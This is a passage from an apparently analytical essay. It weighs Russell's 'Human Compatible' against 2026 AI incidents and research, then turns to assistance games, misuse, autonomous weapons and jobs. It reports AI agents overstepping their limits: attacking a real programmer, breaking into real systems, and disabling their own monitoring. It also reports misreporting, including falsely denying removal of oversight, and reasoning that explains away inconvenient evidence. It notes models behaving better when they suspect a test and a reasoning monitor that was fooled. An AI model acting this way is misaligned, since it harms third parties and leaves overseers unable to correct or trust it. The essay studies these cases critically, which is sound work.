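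When Mythos 5 did consider the maintainer, it often decided, for poor reasons, that the maintainer was a simulated character. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though plenty of human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification, and every one they observed favoured the conclusion that the maintainer wasn't real. Mythos 5 also produced more of these justifications than less capable Anthropic models did, so lack of ability is not a good explanation. The researchers call this a form of motivated reasoning, probably in favour of finishing the task.

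Russell's coffee calculation has no such step, and his Robbie presses the button despite having accurate beliefs about Harriet. But the calculation can show why biased beliefs matter for LeCun's remedy. Suppose Robbie loses 10 for disabling Harriet, and thinks there is a probability *q* that she is a real person rather than a training dummy. Disabling her is worth 1 − 10*q*, and leaving her alone is worth 0.99, so he disables her only if *q* is below 0.001. If his beliefs are unbiased, the penalty protects her very well. If his reasoning pushes *q* to zero whenever she is in his way, the penalty gives her no protection, even if it is raised to 10,000.

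### A hundred simulated scenarios

The institute also wanted to know whether the July attack was a freak event. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises, each with a permitted target and a record of earlier failed attempts. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main stated reason for stopping short in the other runs.

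| Model | Developer | Tried to deliver the code | Main reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Harmful or not allowed |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Harmful or not allowed |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Harmful or not allowed |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Harmful or not allowed |
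| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Harmful or not allowed |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Of the two models that scored zero, Opus 5.5 mostly objected to the attack, while GPT-5.5 mostly found it too difficult. A more capable model with GPT-5.5's attitude might have gone through with it. This may partly explain why the rate rose from 0 to 7 to 32 percent over three successively more capable OpenAI models, and why it rose between Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. On these figures, greater capability alone did not make models more restrained.

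Anthropic's rate then fell almost to zero in its later models. LeCun would presumably call this normal engineering, in which a problem surfaces and engineers fix it. He may be right, but the later models were also much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested, and they may have behaved better for that reason. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2 percent of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the improvement is real.

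The results could also make the models look worse than they are, because if a model realises that the victims are simulated, attacking them shows less about what it would do to real ones. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89 percent of its runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, so its 32 percent is hard to interpret. This concern applies less to Mythos 5, which said so in fewer than 10 percent of runs and had already attacked a real person in July.

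### What Anthropic found in its own tests

Anthropic's models had by then broken into real systems during the company's own hacking exercises. In four incidents covering seven runs, the instructions said there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. In July the company suggested that the models had believed they were in a simulation. By September it blamed biased reasoning and recklessness instead. When it showed separate copies of Mythos 5 single pieces of evidence from the incident, out of context, they were much more likely to recognise that the system was real than the model had been during the task.

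The assessment includes a rough test of whether ability and restraint go together. An internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, also persuaded itself that the internet was a replica, but it stopped attacking as soon as it realised its mistake. Mythos 5 stopped only when Anthropic's researchers gave it unambiguous evidence. That difference would fit Russell's view that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. The difference may have been luck, though, because the research model usually kept attacking when the researchers reran it from points in its transcript.

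An older model, Claude Opus 4.7, identified its target as a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Its failure looks more like a careless contractor's than Robbie's, and clearer instructions would have helped.

Anthropic found no attempt to evade oversight in these incidents and no goal beyond the assigned task, and in some cases the models tried to stop. A search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. So Russell was right that a machine can do harm by single-mindedly pursuing a task, without malice or a survival instinct. The incidents don't demonstrate his stronger claim that such a machine will remove whatever threatens the task, including the people who could switch it off.

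The incidents are mixed evidence for LeCun as well. The safeguards that Anthropic puts on a released model would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth, so effective safeguards exist. But he had thought it would take unbelievable stupidity to run a powerful machine without them, and the causes here were an ordinary testing practice and a wrong setting. Correction was also slower than he expected, since nobody noticed one January incident until August. Anthropic's checks before release had shown no sign of misalignment this severe, and one kind of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning was persuasive.

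Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 scenario as a simulation and found that the model took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. In the institute's scenarios, those two newer models tried to deliver malicious code in at most 1 percent of runs. The tests count different things, but the gap is so wide that neither figure is much of a guide to how often the models would misbehave in ordinary use. Anthropic adds that the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

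### OpenAI's agents and a cancelled model

Two cases at OpenAI are closer to Russell's fear because the agents interfered with their own supervision. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes both. On 3 October, an agent making a repair turned off automatic alerts to the security team, citing an earlier instruction not to send messages that had been given for a different job. The second case was discovered three days later. An agent moving a program to a new system had removed the program's monitoring to match a reference version, then told the user that it hadn't.

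Both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards, and both took routine instructions as permission to weaken them. OpenAI says this could be "benign" over-persistence, but that it doesn't yet have a satisfying explanation. According to Reuters' *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026), the company did not rank the cases among its most severe. Nothing in these accounts shows that either agent wanted to escape supervision. But Robbie doesn't dislike Harriet's off switch either, and a monitor that an agent removes out of tidiness can no longer catch its next mistake. Tidiness is a less plausible explanation for the false denial.

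In September, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model was less honest about what it had done and pushed ahead without asking permission. As LeCun predicted, the company tested a product, found a fault and withheld it. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI credit for that, but objects that such a decision should not be left to a private company.

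The cancellation also shows that developers can't count on each model being better behaved than the last. LeCun had called the dangerous behaviours "easily avoidable by simple terms in the objective", but OpenAI no longer describes them that way. Moon (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* that the company doesn't think the industry has solved these problems well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

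### Evidence of understanding and restraint

Most of what these models do is nothing like the July attack. On ordinary requests, current models don't make the kind of mistake Russell's climate machine makes when it gets rid of people to reduce carbon dioxide, as if it didn't know they would object. Even Mythos 5, at its worst, could say that its plan would hurt someone. Mitchell was right that a machine of broad ability would pick up much common sense from human culture, and the literal-minded genie is now a poor guide to how machines go wrong.

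There is also evidence of good conduct. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether four frontier models would sabotage research and found no confirmed case. OpenAI reports that across more than 54,000 simulated internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. In UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), however, Astra misbehaved more than Sol. Both results may be sound, because a model can behave better on average but worse when it is stuck. Most coding tasks have a legitimate solution, whereas the institute's exercises began with a string of failures.

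Some restraint learned in one setting carries over to others. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. This cut a model's own misbehaviour to about zero on one test of fictional dilemmas, even though giving advice is quite different from acting. Training models on stories of AIs behaving well and on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped. Training directly on cases like the test raised the test score but did not improve the results of separate audits.

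This fits Yoshua Bengio's 2019 hope that learned values would handle surprises better than hard rules. It gives Mitchell less support, because the values came from deliberate training and not from general ability alone. Anthropic similarly found in September that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a test kept out of training. But Jack Lindsey (December 2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

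### Have the debaters changed their minds?

Bengio's position has changed the most. He was the mediator in 2019, but at the Munk Debate in Toronto in June 2023, he and Max Tegmark argued that AI research poses an existential threat. LeCun and Mitchell argued the other side, so nearly four years of rapid progress had not changed either of their minds.

That debate took place three years before the incidents of 2026, which both sides would need to explain. LeCun could say that today's models aren't the autonomous machines he had in mind in 2019, when he compared arguing about them to arguing about "the sex of angels", and that engineers can still retrain or withdraw every model that misbehaved. Mitchell could say that a system which recognises a real person and then explains away the evidence that he is real lacks the integrated intelligence she was writing about. That description fits Mythos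 5 fairly well, but it isn't very reassuring, because the model was able to attack a real programmer without that kind of intelligence.

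## Has an assistant been built on these principles?

Developers trained the models behind the 2026 incidents in the usual way, so those incidents don't show how a machine built on Russell's principles would behave. Until recently, people could build such a machine only for the smallest tasks.

### Why assistance games are hard to solve

Suppose Robbie the robot is helping Harriet build a house out of blocks, and only she knows what it should look like. Before he places a block, he should consider how she would react if she wanted each of the possible houses, what her reaction would teach him, and what he would do next. So he has to plan for how his own beliefs will change as well as where the blocks will go. This is feasible with ten possible houses, but the number of cases soon grows too large to work through.

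Harriet also adapts to Robbie. If he is good at roofs, she will leave the roof to him and start on the garden wall. Robbie therefore needs a model of how she responds to his actions. If the model is wrong, he may work well with the imaginary Harriet he trained with but badly with the real one.

*AssistanceZero* (2025), by Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues including Russell and Anca Dragan, reports a much larger test than those in earlier research. According to the paper, earlier researchers had mostly used small two-dimensional grids with about ten possible rewards or fewer, and goals such as collecting lemons or gemstones.

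### Building houses in Minecraft

The researchers used a simplified version of Minecraft, a video game in which players build things out of cubes. The space measures 11 by 10 by 10, and each location holds one of ten block types, counting air. The person sees a blueprint of the house, but the assistant doesn't. There are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses and more than 20,000 possible actions, though most are invalid at any moment. Both players gain 1 point when either places or removes a block correctly, and both lose 1 point when either makes a mistake.

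If Robbie is 90 percent sure that a location should hold stone, placing stone there is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If he is only 30 percent sure, it is worth 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so he should watch Harriet a little longer instead.

The researchers first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that makes actions more likely if they have led to reward. Most guesses are wrong early in training, so the assistant learned to build almost nothing. The best of many variants, which rewarded the assistant only for blocks it placed itself, built 7.2 percent of the house. The researchers warned that this reward could be dangerous, because the assistant might earn more reward by stopping the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

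Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, extends AlphaZero, which taught itself to play chess and Go at a superhuman level. AlphaZero searches through possible moves, but it has to know the rules for winning and what each move leads to. In an assistance game the reward depends on a hidden goal, and the next position depends on the person. AssistanceZero learns to predict both:

1. A neural network takes in everything that has happened so far. It estimates the probability of each block type at each location in the finished house, what the person will do next, which actions look promising for the assistant, and how much reward is still to come.
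2. A search simulates possible futures. It picks a promising action, samples a reply from the predictions about the person, and scores both using the probabilities for the house.
3. The assistant acts on the results of many such simulations, sees what the person really does, and repeats the process.
4. After a batch of games, training adjusts the network to match the search's choices, the rewards that followed, the person's actions and the true house, which the training program knows.

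With one simulated builder, AssistanceZero built 27 percent of the house and cut the builder's actions from 200 to 158. A version without memory built nothing useful, which is expected because the evidence about the house comes from what the person has already done.

The assistant did just as well when the researchers switched off the search after training. Running it without search takes less computation, but it also means that the finished network could choose its actions without using the explicit probabilities for the house that had helped to train it. Whether it would still act sensibly in an unfamiliar situation depends on what it learned, which is the usual worry about goals that arise in training.

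### Which simulated Harriet?

Laidlaw and colleagues also compared eight models of the builder, using recordings of five people building houses in 18 sessions. After five minutes, people had completed an average of 42 percent of the house. Two models that only pursued reward had completed 96 and 97 percent, but predicted people's actions very poorly. The model that imitated all the recordings predicted actions well but completed only 17 percent. The researchers chose a combination of imitation and planning, which completed 44 percent.

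Assistants trained with the reward-pursuing models did worst. One of those models approximated the usual formula for human error, which was a poor substitute for data on real people even in a world of blocks where everyone can see the goal on a blueprint.

### Comparison with ordinary training

The researchers used the combined model as the builder and compared AssistanceZero with two assistants trained more like today's commercial systems. The first learned to predict what a builder would do next, much as a coding tool completes a programmer's line. The second was a copy of the first, trained further to imitate an expert human helper.

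| Assistant | House completed | Builder's actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the builder | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also imitates an expert helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

In a study, sixteen people then each built the same house five times, once for practice and then, in varying order, alone, with the imitating assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human player. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. They were impressed that AssistanceZero learned from corrections. If it had built a wall too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

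This is good evidence that assistance games can produce a helpful assistant in a fairly complicated world. The comparison with ordinary training is less convincing. The imitating assistant learned from only nine sessions of expert help, while AssistanceZero practised at length with a simulated builder. The comparison also didn't include a full version of RLHF, the method behind most chatbots. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that RLHF would require people to judge single actions, and it is hard to say whether a step to the left is more helpful than a step up.

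The study didn't test safety. Nobody tried to switch the assistant off, and a builder's true goal was always an arrangement of blocks, which the network could represent. Harriet's real preferences may include things that Robbie can't represent, and in that case the guarantees for assistance games don't hold.

### A guarantee for learning together

Two papers from July 2026 are more theoretical. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), also co-authored by Russell, examines whether two players who start without a common code can learn to cooperate. In each round Harriet has a preference that Robbie can't see. She acts, he responds, and they receive the same reward, between 0 and 1. The researchers compare the total reward after *T* rounds with what the best pair of fixed plans, chosen with full knowledge of her preferences,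 would have earned. Even a small game, with 10 possible preferences and five actions for each player, has 5¹⁰ × 5⁵, or about 30 billion, possible pairs of plans.

Their main theorem says that there are reasonably fast learning algorithms for both players that together earn at least

(1 − 1/e) × (the best total) − (a loss that grows roughly as *T*^(3/4))

The first factor is about 0.63. The loss per round shrinks slowly as they play, and halving it takes about 16 times as many rounds. If they agree beforehand on a code that lets Harriet announce a change of plan, four times as many rounds are enough.

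The 63 percent comes from diminishing returns. Robbie's plan gives one response to each of Harriet's actions, and she picks the action whose response suits her best. Each new response gives her another option, but the more good options she already has, the less a new one adds. Fast algorithms can exploit this pattern. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove that no fast algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage in every game, unless a large class of hard problems has fast randomised solutions. In many games the players may do much better.

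The assumptions are demanding. Harriet must also follow a learning algorithm, one that works out a good joint plan from all her past preferences and then carries out her half of it. Robbie sees the reward after every round, as if Harriet gave him an accurate score for each cup of coffee, whereas in the original assistance game he never sees it. Her preferences may change from round to round, but not in response to anything Robbie does. The researchers prove fundamental limits on learning when Robbie's actions can affect her preferences, so the guarantee doesn't cover a feed that changes what its users want.

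They left open how to extend the result to long tasks with one fixed preference, such as building a house. The theorem improves on showing only that a robot does no harm on average, but it is much weaker than the guarantee Russell sketched in his book, that a machine would come very close to the best possible.

### Correcting a robot in one move

The other July paper, *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026), is about a robot that misreads a correction. One block sits on top of another, and Harriet and Robbie will each add one more. The wide shape needs both new blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

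Suppose Harriet wants the wide shape, but Robbie gives it a probability of only 0.25. She puts her block at the side. Someone who wanted the wide shape would certainly do that, and someone who wanted the tall one would do it half the time, so Robbie's probability for the wide shape rises to 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.375) = 0.4. He still thinks the tall shape is more likely, so he puts his block on top. If she had put hers on top, he would have put his at the side, so she gets the tall shape either way. This happens whenever his starting probability for the wide shape is below one third, however rational he takes her to be.

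Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's method has Robbie assume that Harriet is trying to be understood. He works out what she would do with a naive robot that reasons as above but sometimes makes mistakes. If she wanted the tall shape, she would do better to start on top, because that would leave the naive robot less uncertain about what she wants. With one setting for the robot's mistakes, starting on top is worth about 1.76 to her and starting at the side about 1.20. So if she starts at the side, Robbie concludes that she wants the wide shape and finishes it.

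They prove that this reasoning gives the best possible result in any game where each goal has its own signal and using that signal carries no penalty. Their algorithm checks whether a game meets these conditions in about the time it would need to plan for a known goal. They tested it on the two shapes in simulation, across the full range of starting probabilities, and varied how rational Harriet was. In the limit of a perfectly rational Harriet, the new robot always understood her.

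No people took part, and the method depends on Harriet knowing how Robbie will interpret her moves. Suppose she builds as if she were alone and wants the wide shape a quarter of the time. The ordinary robot always finishes the tall shape, so it is right 75 percent of the time. The new robot takes every block at the side to mean "wide", including those placed there half the time by a Harriet who wants the tall shape, so it is right only 62.5 percent of the time. If she signals properly, it is right every time. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac respond to this kind of concern by saying that their robot at least gives people more control over the result. Here, a Harriet who wants the wide shape can get it, but she first has to learn how the robot interprets her blocks.

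This paper also uses "corrigible" narrowly, to mean that Harriet can steer Robbie to any goal on his list. It doesn't mean that he will let her switch him off when her goal isn't on the list.

### Learning first or learning while acting

Most developers who train machines on human preferences separate learning from acting. They collect judgements, fit a reward function to them, and then train the machine to maximise it. In *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), Rohin Shah and colleagues at Berkeley compared this with assistance, in which the machine learns while it acts, and argued that assistance can serve people better.

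Suppose Harriet wants a pie and is out until six. If Robbie has to finish learning before he acts, he can't start until he has asked her which filling she wants. In an assistance game, he can make the pastry, which every pie needs, and ask about the filling when she gets home. He needn't ask about cherries if there are none in the house. He can also learn from what she does while he cooks, for example if she moves the sugar out of his reach. Similarly, the Minecraft assistant watched a player outline a foundation and then dug it out, before it could have known what the roof would look like.

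The separation also removes Robbie's reason to defer. Once the learning phase ends, his reward function is fixed, and he is back in the standard model with a better-informed objective. Developers can reopen the learning phase, but he has no reason to want them to. The drawback of assistance is that it is hard to build, as AssistanceZero was, mainly because it needs a realistic model of the person. AssistanceZero's experiments don't settle which approach is better, because neither of the rival methods learned a reward function and then maximised it.

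### Do the assistants people use keep track of their doubts?

No widely used assistant is publicly known to assign explicit probabilities to what its user wants and choose its actions by them. Some recommender systems do estimate how unsure they are about what someone will click on, but their objective, clicks, is fixed. Language models can ask questions and express doubt, but Laidlaw and colleagues argue that RLHF discourages this because it rewards a model for a single answer that people rate highly. In an extreme case, Pearl reports that GPT-6.1 Astra, the model OpenAI cancelled in September 2026, pushed ahead without permission and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

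Laidlaw and colleagues propose training language models on assistance games instead. One model would play a user with a hidden task, the assistant would talk to it over several turns, and another model would judge at the end whether the assistant had done the task. An assistant would gain nothing by fooling only the user, but it would still be rewarded if it could fool the judge.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, September 2026) describes a research system that adds the missing uncertainty without new training. A language model writes several guesses about what the user means and scores how well each fits the conversation. The system then simulates the user's answers to possible questions and asks one only if the expected improvement justifies interrupting the user.

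Suppose Harriet asks for coffee, and Robbie thinks there is a 70 percent chance she wants it black and a 30 percent chance she wants it white. The right coffee is worth 10 to her and the wrong one 2. Bringing black coffee at once is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6. If a question costs her 1, asking first is worth 10 − 1 = 9, so he should ask. But if she can exchange a wrong cup at a cost of 2, bringing black coffee at once is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 8 = 9.4, so he should do that instead.

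On a test of household tasks, the system satisfied 56 to 59 percent of users' preferences, compared with 44 percent for a model trained specifically to ask questions, and it asked only about a fifth as many questions as that model. Ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions the more reasoning effort they used, so more reasoning alone doesn't seem to produce the habit of asking that Russell wants. However, the users were simulated by another language model, and the system also relies on a language model to guess what users want. If those guesses leave out what the user has in mind, the system's calculations can't correct for the omission.

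### Russell's view in October 2026

Russell said "I think it's about time" of the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the interview, reports that he first used the term "alignment" for machines' goals in 2014 and now regrets it. He says people take it to mean that the only solution is a machine that matches us perfectly and knows exactly what we want, which he considers unattainable. He also thinks it is a mistake to treat alignment as something engineers do once before leaving the system to run by itself. He criticised a proposal from Anthropic's leaders to slow AI development, and called instead for compulsory state certification of models before release, similar to that for passenger aircraft.

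Most of this is already in the book, though the headline makes it sound like a retreat. A machine that engineers align once and then leave to pursue its goal is a standard-model machine, and Russell has always denied that anyone could get its goal exactly right. He also told Scott Alexander in 2022 that his approach does not require perfection.

His remark that alignment is never finished fits the book less well, because the second principle requires only that the machine start out uncertain. If perfect alignment is unattainable, Robbie is wrong if it stops deferring because it concludes it has finished learning, and the three principles don't prevent that mistake.

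## Misuse, autonomous weapons and human enfeeblement

A machine that always does what its owner wants can still do great harm, because some owners want harmful things. Rohin Shah notes in his summary of the book that powerful AI could bring more surveillance, blackmail, fake news and autonomous weapons even if people keep control of it. Russell covers such misuses in chapter 4. In chapter 10 he warns that even without bad owners, machines may serve people so well that people stop learning to do things themselves.

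The three principles give little protection against misuse, since a criminal, whom Russell calls Dr. Evil, can build a machine that doesn't follow them. Russell worries less that Dr. Evil's schemes will succeed than that Dr. Evil will lose control of a badly designed machine with an evil objective and access to weapons. Russell wants regulation but admits that enforcing it would be hard. Police are already failing to contain ordinary cybercrime, which has over two billion victims and costs about $600 billion a year, according to one report he cites.

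### Harms that once needed many helpers

The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, kept files on most of the country's households. By some estimates, more than a quarter of working-age adults informed for it, and it accumulated about twenty billion pages of records, which was becoming more than any human organisation could process. Software that understands speech, text and video can do this work without informants or clerks. A government could use it to monitor and control each citizen individually, as if everyone had a personal Stasi officer.

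Blackmail can grow in the same way. A program searches someone's messages until it finds something they shouldn't be doing, then writes to them and demands money. The payments serve as a reward signal for reinforcement learning, so the program can improve with each victim. In early 2015, Russell suggested to a security expert that this might soon be feasible, and the expert said it was already happening.

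Tailored persuasion also improves through feedback. A system can choose a message to suit what Harriet already believes, see how long she reads it and which links she follows, and adjust the next message. Earlier propagandists couldn't tell who had read a poster. Deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings of real people, add false evidence, and large numbers of fake accounts can spread it.

Governments could also score citizens' behaviour and reward or punish them accordingly. Russell objects that this would spoil the behaviour it was meant to encourage. If Harriet earns points for visiting a sick friend, the friend can no longer be sure why she came. People would also start to pursue points instead of virtue, as universities pursue their rankings. The state would therefore repeat the standard model's mistake, but with people instead of machines.

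Russell proposes a right to "mental security", the right to live in a largely true information environment. He knows that nobody wants a Ministry of Truth, so most of his suggestions are indirect. Some hotel-review sites accept reviews only from guests who have paid for a room, which makes fake reviews expensive, and he would like other platforms to impose similar costs on lying. He also suggests penalties for faking recordings of real people. In *Russell’s Human Compatible*, Robin Hanson doubts that laws against lying can go much further, because there are so many borderline cases, and adds that people often prefer to deal with lies in other ways. Requiring reviewers to have paid for a room is one of those other ways, so the two men disagree less than Hanson implies.

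### Automated decisions and jobs

In the film *Elysium*, a man explains to a mechanical parole officer why it shouldn't extend his sentence, and it tells him off for his attitude. Russell sees two threats to human dignity here. People lose their say in decisions about themselves, and whoever installed the machine evidently thought the circumstances of the people being judged weren't worth a person's time. European law gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions with serious effects, but Russell doubted it would make much difference, because automated decisions are so much cheaper.

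Automated decisions can also be biased. Leaving race out of the data doesn't prevent this, because other facts, such as a postcode, can stand in for it. Designers also can't satisfy every reasonable definition of fairness at once. Suppose 100 people in each of two districts apply for a loan, and 80 in the first district and 50 in the second would repay it. A perfect predictor approves 80 and 50. A bank that wants to approve 65% of applicants in each district has to refuse 15 people in the first who would have repaid and lend to 15 in the second who won't. Russell hoped that people who understood this trade-off would at least choose deliberately.

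His chapter on misuse also covers job losses, although automating work isn't misuse. He uses house painting to explain how technology affects employment. Suppose painting a house takes 20 days with a small brush, and 1,000 households a year pay for it, which makes 20,000 days of work. A better brush halves the time, and the lower price attracts 3,000 households, so the work rises to 30,000 days. Spray guns then cut the time to 2 days, and even painting all 5,000 houses in the area takes only 10,000 days. Better tools therefore create jobs at first and destroy them later. Russell thought that most industries would eventually reach the second stage, and that within a few decades machines might do nearly all routine physical and mental labour more cheaply than people.

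Russell expected that most people would then work in personal services, helping each other to live well. But societies would first have to learn how to do this properly. Orthopaedic surgeons earn far more than childminders partly because centuries of research have made their treatments work, whereas the science of happiness and fulfilment is still weak. He wants decades of research on it and regrets that nobody started long ago.

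Russell said that he was not qualified to judge an economic question but that it was too important to leave to economists. Hanson was unimpressed and replied that a writer should have some insight that others lack, as well as an important topic.

### Weapons that choose their own targets

Russell has campaigned longest against lethal autonomous weapons, which find, select and kill people without human intervention. He compares their autonomy to that of a chess program, which is told to win but decides which pieces to take. The weapons don't have to be conscious or very clever, and he thinks a self-driving car probably needs more intelligence. One of his examples, Israel's Harop, already existed in 2019. It is a flying bomb with a ten-foot wingspan that can circle an area for up to six hours and destroy whatever fits a description, such as "looks like a tank".

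Russell's main argument against autonomous weapons is that they are *scalable*, meaning that an attacker who buys a million times more hardware can kill a million times more people. An army that wants to fly 10,000 armed drones at once, each with its own pilot, has to recruit and train 10,000 people, some of whom may refuse an order to massacre civilians. If the drones select their own targets, a handful of people may be enough to launch them all.

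Russell classes autonomous weapons as weapons of mass destruction, and thinks they would suit an attacker better than nuclear weapons in some ways. They leave buildings intact and can select people by age, sex, uniform or skin colour. Any use of a nuclear weapon crosses a threshold that governments have respected since 1945, but no similar threshold separates a drone attack that kills a hundred people from one that kills a hundred thousand.

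In 2017 Russell and the Future of Life Institute released *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which palm-sized drones use face recognition to hunt down politicians and student activists. Campaigners showed it at the United Nations in Geneva that November. At the end of the film, Russell says that the technology it depicts already exists in separate pieces. In *Human Compatible* he says he has heard that the Swiss defence department built and tested a real one, and that it worked. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies military technology, objected in *Why You Shouldn't Fear "Slaughterbots"* (2017) that the film ignores defences, and that terrorists would find it hard to obtain such drones in large numbers. Defences may well protect soldiers and presidents, but it's less clear that they could protect a whole city's population.

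Hanson questions Russell's claim that building machines that can decide to kill is a bad idea. He asks why machines couldn't sometimes make fewer errors, so that armies came closer to killing only the right people. That is possible, but it doesn't answer the argument about scale. Suppose human crews kill the wrong person in 10 of every 100 strikes and machines in only 2. If machines are so cheap that the army makes 1,000 strikes instead of 100, wrongful deaths rise from 10 to 20. Greater accuracy also helps a government that wants to kill only the members of one ethnic group. Hanson's point is strongest for a lawful army that would have made the same number of strikes anyway.

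### The treaty talks of 2026

Diplomats have discussed a treaty on autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under a convention on conventional weapons whose members can act only by consensus. Most governments want rules. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), a resolution passed by 164 votes to 6 with 7 abstentions, urged the convention's members to finish drafting the elements of an agreement "with a view to future negotiations". In September 2026 the convention's expert group, with 128 states taking part, agreed on a text, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

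The next step was to turn this into treaty negotiations. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes a plan by the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer for fifteen days of negotiation in each of the next two years. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for another UN resolution on the subject. Midway through the decisive conference in November, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a legally binding agreement.

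Russia then refused to accept the word "negotiate", as Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. The conference overran into the early hours of 21 November and settled on "elaborate". Governments will spend two years elaborating an instrument whose content and legal force are undecided, and any member can still block the result. AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that the United States and Russia, which have the technology, are reluctant to be constrained. The conference's president, Julien Thöni, expects the talks to determine which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which ones states can merely regulate.

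The Express Tribune reports that countries already have and use weapons that can select and attack targets without human intervention. In *Killer robots*, Foulkes (2026) reports that humanitarian groups warn that military AI is advancing far faster than diplomacy. Russell was right that the weapons were not science fiction, though none of these accounts describes a swarm that hunts people by their faces, as in the film. His campaign has so far won over most governments, but it has not bound those whose weapons matter most.

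### Did Russell cry wolf?

David Leslie praised the book's discussion of misuse, but Scott Alexander liked it much less. On Slate Star Codex he complained that Russell describes each danger in alarming terms and then mentions in passing that studies don't really support it. He imagined sceptics in 2040 asking why they should believe AI scientists about superintelligence when the same scientists used to worry about deepfakes. He thought weak claims about the present could be harder to defend than extreme ones about the far future, because people can check claims about the present. Alexander partly withdrew the objection, adding that society rarely punishes anyone for being wrong. Zack Davis, a commenter, gave a better reason for accuracy when he argued that readers need the evidence that actually convinced a writer to judge for themselves.

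Deepfakes were Alexander's main example. In January 2020 he wrote that they had been around for a couple of years with no worse result than a few teenagers making pornography. He also asked why anyone would believe a fake video of a president ordering a nuclear strike if they wouldn't believe a fake memo. A fraud in Hong Kong in early 2024 suggests that a fake video can persuade someone who doubts a written message. An employee of the engineering firm Arup suspected a trick when he received a message asking for secret payments. He then joined a video call with what looked and sounded like his colleagues, and sent the fraudsters about $25 million.

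Russell's warning has proved more accurate than Alexander's view that deepfakes were little to worry about. But one fraud doesn't show that people are about to lose the concept of truth, a press claim that Alexander mocked.

His argument about bias was stronger. He argued that the best-known cases arose from conflicting definitions of fairness, which human judges can't satisfy either, and that nobody had shown algorithms to be more biased than people in general. Russell makes the same mathematical point, so they differ mainly over how much alarm it justifies.

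Alexander wrote that the evidence still suggested automation wasn't destroying jobs. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, found the same for early chatbots. They surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in eleven exposed occupations, compared the answers with official records, and ruled out average effects on pay or hours of more than a percent or two. But Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used American payroll data and found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed work. Both studies cover a period before agents could do a large share of freelance projects, so they provide little evidence about later effects on jobs.

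### Why people might stop learning

Russell estimates that more than a hundred billion people have lived, and that they have spent about a trillion person-years learning and teaching. Until now, civilisation could continue only if each generation learned what the last one knew, because only people could put the knowledge in books to use. Machines can now store knowledge and act on it. If they run the water supply, people have less practical reason to learn how to run it, and once nobody knows how, relearning it will be very hard.

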